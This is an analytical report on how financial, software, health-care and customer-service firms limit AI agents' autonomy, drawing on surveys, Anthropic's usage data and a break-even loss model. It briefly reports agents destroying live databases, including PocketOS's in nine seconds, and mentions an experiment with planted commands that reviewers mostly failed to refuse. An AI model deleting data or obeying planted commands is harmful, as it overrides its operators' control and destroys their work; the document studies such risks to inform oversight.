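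Financial firms can use agents widely while letting few of them act alone. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of British financial firms used AI, but only one use in 50 made fully autonomous decisions, as The Stack reported. The British survey is older, and regulators are updating it. But the results don't necessarily conflict, because the 93% is a share of firms and the one in 50 is a share of uses. A bank that let one of its 50 uses of AI act alone would be among the 93%, even if a person was still involved in the other 49. In a third survey, described by the law firm Burges Salmon, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about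 21% had got past the pilot stage.

### What firms let their agents do

Engineers who build agents can describe the limits more exactly than executives can. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot.

Of the 60 systems with data on this, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Of 31 systems with data on evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's work, 52% used another model and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

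Ordinary failures alone justify a step limit. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. A limit of ten steps does much less to prevent severe failures, because an agent can delete a database in a single step.

The interviewed teams protected themselves against larger losses mainly by restricting access:

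- One agent that investigates faults in live systems can write a bug report but can't change anything.
- Agents that can make changes work in a separate test environment first, and their changes have to pass automatic checks.
- One team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, so it can't show someone a file they couldn't open themselves.
- Several teams released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there cost less and an expert is close by.

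These limits match the containment measures that theory recommends, since they depend on whether an action can be reversed and what the agent can access. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieve confidential data, so firms seem to control which data an agent can reach and for whom, rather than keeping agents away from sensitive data altogether. The size of the possible damage also matters. Most AI uses in the British finance survey were of "low materiality", for example because they affected few customers.

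Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of tasks in advance. The one team that let its agent explore freely did so only in a test environment.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks, and they offer the results as evidence of how teams think, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Their sample also leaves out firms that considered using an agent and decided against it, and those firms may have set the strictest limits.

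Checking is also common among a broader group of firms. Among British firms that used AI, 84% told DSIT that people checked its output at least to some extent, 67% said they checked it significantly, and only 2% did no checking. But managers who report that people check may not know what those people catch. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, professional testers reviewed every request but refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

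### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage data from people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, and from customers who build their own agents on its models. For the second group, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual agent actions. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

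If that share applied to the firm in the running example, and a run had 100 actions, the agent would take less than one irreversible action per run on average. Having a person approve only those actions, at $5 each, would cost about $4 a run, far less than the expected loss of $100. Many firms could therefore afford to draw the line at irreversible actions, at least on paper.

The 0.8% figure is uncertain, though. Claude judged each action in isolation and often couldn't know whether a backup existed. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents make many small edits, and some of the riskiest may have been simulations. If people supervised irreversible actions only as often as other actions, about one action in 460 would be both irreversible and unsupervised, or roughly one for every five runs of 100 actions.

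People supervised agents less on harder tasks, which is some reason for concern. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This seems to be because approving every step takes longer when there are more steps. But in the break-even model, the value of a check depends on the loss it prevents as well as its cost, and nothing suggests that failures on complex tasks cause smaller losses.

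Anthropic also followed Claude Code users over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

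This is sensible for ordinary failures, which an experienced user has seen many times and can recognise early, but much less so for severe ones. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a severe failure only show that the risk is below 1 in 250, which is 20 times the break-even risk in the running example. Even if the true risk were 1 in 2,500, twice the break-even level, a user would have a 74% chance of seeing no severe failures in 750 sessions. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

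Growing trust may not be the only cause of the trend. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users were just changing a setting they had never liked. Users who had a bad experience may also have left before their 750th session, which would make those who remained look more trusting.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. A more basic objection is that a 50% completion rate is no evidence of how often the failures end in disaster. A user who stops the agent after 45 minutes may be giving up useful work or managing a risk that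 the benchmark doesn't measure. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if people use it for longer.

### Software, finance, health care and customer service

Firms have delegated the most to agents in software development, where tests can catch many errors and developers can restore old versions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code have given it more autonomy over time, and so has the company's own policy. With an automatic check in place, the agent can now make more routine edits without human approval, but Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

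In finance, Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a Bank of England representative describing the Bank's approach to AI as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human "somewhere in the loop". This is a very loose limit on delegation, because it covers both someone who approves a payment and someone who reads about it the next morning, too late to stop it. Financial firms' actual use of AI is more informative. Four of their five most common uses are in the back office, and process automation is the most common, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Back-office work can be risky even though customers don't see it. Nick Leeson, for example, hid his losses in Barings' back office.

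In America, 27.6% of health-care businesses use AI, compared with 24.6% of businesses overall. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* found that 14% of health-care respondents to a 2025 survey used agents for managing knowledge, a task far removed from treating patients. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores how confident it is in each answer, and experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

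The random sample is the more useful part of this design. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were poor at telling their own successes from their failures, and a separate model may not be much better at it. If that model is confident but wrong about a case, only the random sample can catch the mistake. The team learns about some mistakes only much later, when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

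Customer service leaves less time for checks. Two of the interviewed teams run voice agents that have to answer at the speed of a conversation, so a person can't approve each sentence. Teams whose agents deal with outsiders therefore tend to set limits before the conversation starts, restricting the agent to particular documents and a fixed sequence of actions, and requiring a person's approval at critical steps. Such an agent could still misquote a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did, but it couldn't pay the refund on its own if that step needed approval.

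### What changes after a severe failure

The clearest changes after the incidents of 2025 and 2026 came from suppliers. Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones, and Railway, which hosted PocketOS, began delaying deletions made by agents. Both changes limit what a bad command can destroy, and neither company told customers to stop using agents.

Railway closed the gap only after the PocketOS case had drawn wide attention, although another customer had already lost a database in the same way. Publicity may not be the whole explanation, since a second failure is also evidence that the risk is higher than it seemed. But delaying deletion costs little more than storage, so it would have been worth doing after the first loss.

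An announcement doesn't show that a change will last, but some kinds of change are more likely to last than others. Railway's delay works without anybody remembering it and will continue until somebody removes it. A new rule that a person must approve each action needs constant attention. If Claude Code is any guide, people gradually stop approving each action, and the firm ends up delegating more without having decided to.

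### Do the lines follow expected loss?

Firms' use of read-only access, test environments and internal releases fits the break-even rule, which restricts a task when its expected loss is large compared with its saving. But hardly any firm seems to do the calculation. Only 39% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed had been compared with an alternative such as existing software or people, and 26% of respondents said no meaningful comparison existed. Without a comparison, a firm can't subtract the risk its own staff would have caused from the agent's risk. Firms also rarely adopt agents for safety. Only 12% of practitioners wanted to reduce risk, while 80% wanted higher productivity.

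It is hard to tell whether firms are responding to expected loss or to visibility, because the two often coincide. An email to a customer is irreversible and also embarrassing. Separating them would take a pair of jobs like these, each with 2,000 runs a year:

| | Internal database job | Customer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per run | $20 | $20 |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
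| Cost of a failure | $1 million | $500 |
| Expected loss per run | $100 | $5 |
| Failures | One every five years | 20 a year |

The firm should delegate the chatbot's job and refuse the database job. A manager who reacts to the failures she sees would do the opposite, since the chatbot causes trouble every few weeks and the database job probably never has. None of the surveys covers pairs like this, so it is unclear whether firms that release agents to employees first are following the break-even rule. The practice fits the rule if internal mistakes cost less, but an internal agent with access to live data may be more dangerous than a customer-facing one.

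Evidence is mixed on whether the line depends on familiarity. Claude Code users supervise less as they gain experience, as one would expect if it did, even though they learn little about severe failures from that experience. But when Ferrando and colleagues surveyed firms across the euro area, distrust was more common in the sectors that know AI best. Among firms that used AI moderately, rarely or never, 23% of those in information technology and research said distrust of the results held them back, compared with 9% in accommodation and transport. Familiarity may make people comfortable with a particular tool on a particular task while also teaching them how AI fails in general.

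Regulation doesn't seem to keep firms from using AI. Finance and health care are heavily regulated, and both use AI more than average. But regulation does narrow what firms use it for. In five of the 20 teams' projects, old systems and existing security or compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. Only 17% of surveyed practitioners ranked compliance as their top priority, compared with 38% for technical performance, which includes reliability. Firms that compliance had stopped entirely wouldn't have been in the sample, so the true effect is probably larger.

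Public scrutiny may also matter. Distrust of AI's results was the main obstacle for 19% of companies listed on a stock exchange but only 1% of those backed by venture capital. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that listed companies have more to lose from a public mistake. The difference also fits the theory of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, since a start-up can lose only what its investors have put in. But the survey probably included few venture-backed firms, and its questions covered all kinds of AI, so this is weak evidence at most.

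### Other reasons to delegate slowly

Firms may also keep work with people for reasons unrelated to disasters. In the euro-area survey, 25% of the firms that weren't heavy users cited a lack of skills, 19% incompatible systems, 16% a lack of usefulness and 9% costs above the expected benefit, which together make up more than two-thirds of the answers. The rest cited distrust of the results (13%) or concerns about data, privacy and ethics (19%), and only some of those firms can have had severe losses in mind. Among firms that didn't use AI at all, 30% said it wasn't useful to them (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026, *Adopting and investing in AI*).

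Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to connect an agent to a firm's systems and maintain the connection. For the firm in the running example, that is $50 a run, which cuts the saving from $200 to $150 and the break-even probability from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 6,700. The firm should still delegate. A smaller firm with 200 runs a year would pay $500 a run to save $200, so it should refuse even an agent that never fails. Costs like these could explain why large organisations are expanding their use of agents while smaller ones are not, even if both see the risk the same way. Running costs matter too. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that they are holding back AI use at several companies.

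The savings may also be small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before agents could do much, and the executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of American executives, did find reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones.

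Firms that overestimate the saving will accept too much risk, and firms that underestimate it will refuse agents worth using. In the running example, if the true saving were $50 a run instead of $200, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 20,000, and the firm should refuse an agent it now accepts. A low rate of delegation is therefore weak evidence of excessive caution. Firms may delegate little because they fear a disaster, because they would save very little, or because an agent can't yet use their systems. The surveys of AI in general suggest that the last two reasons are more common.
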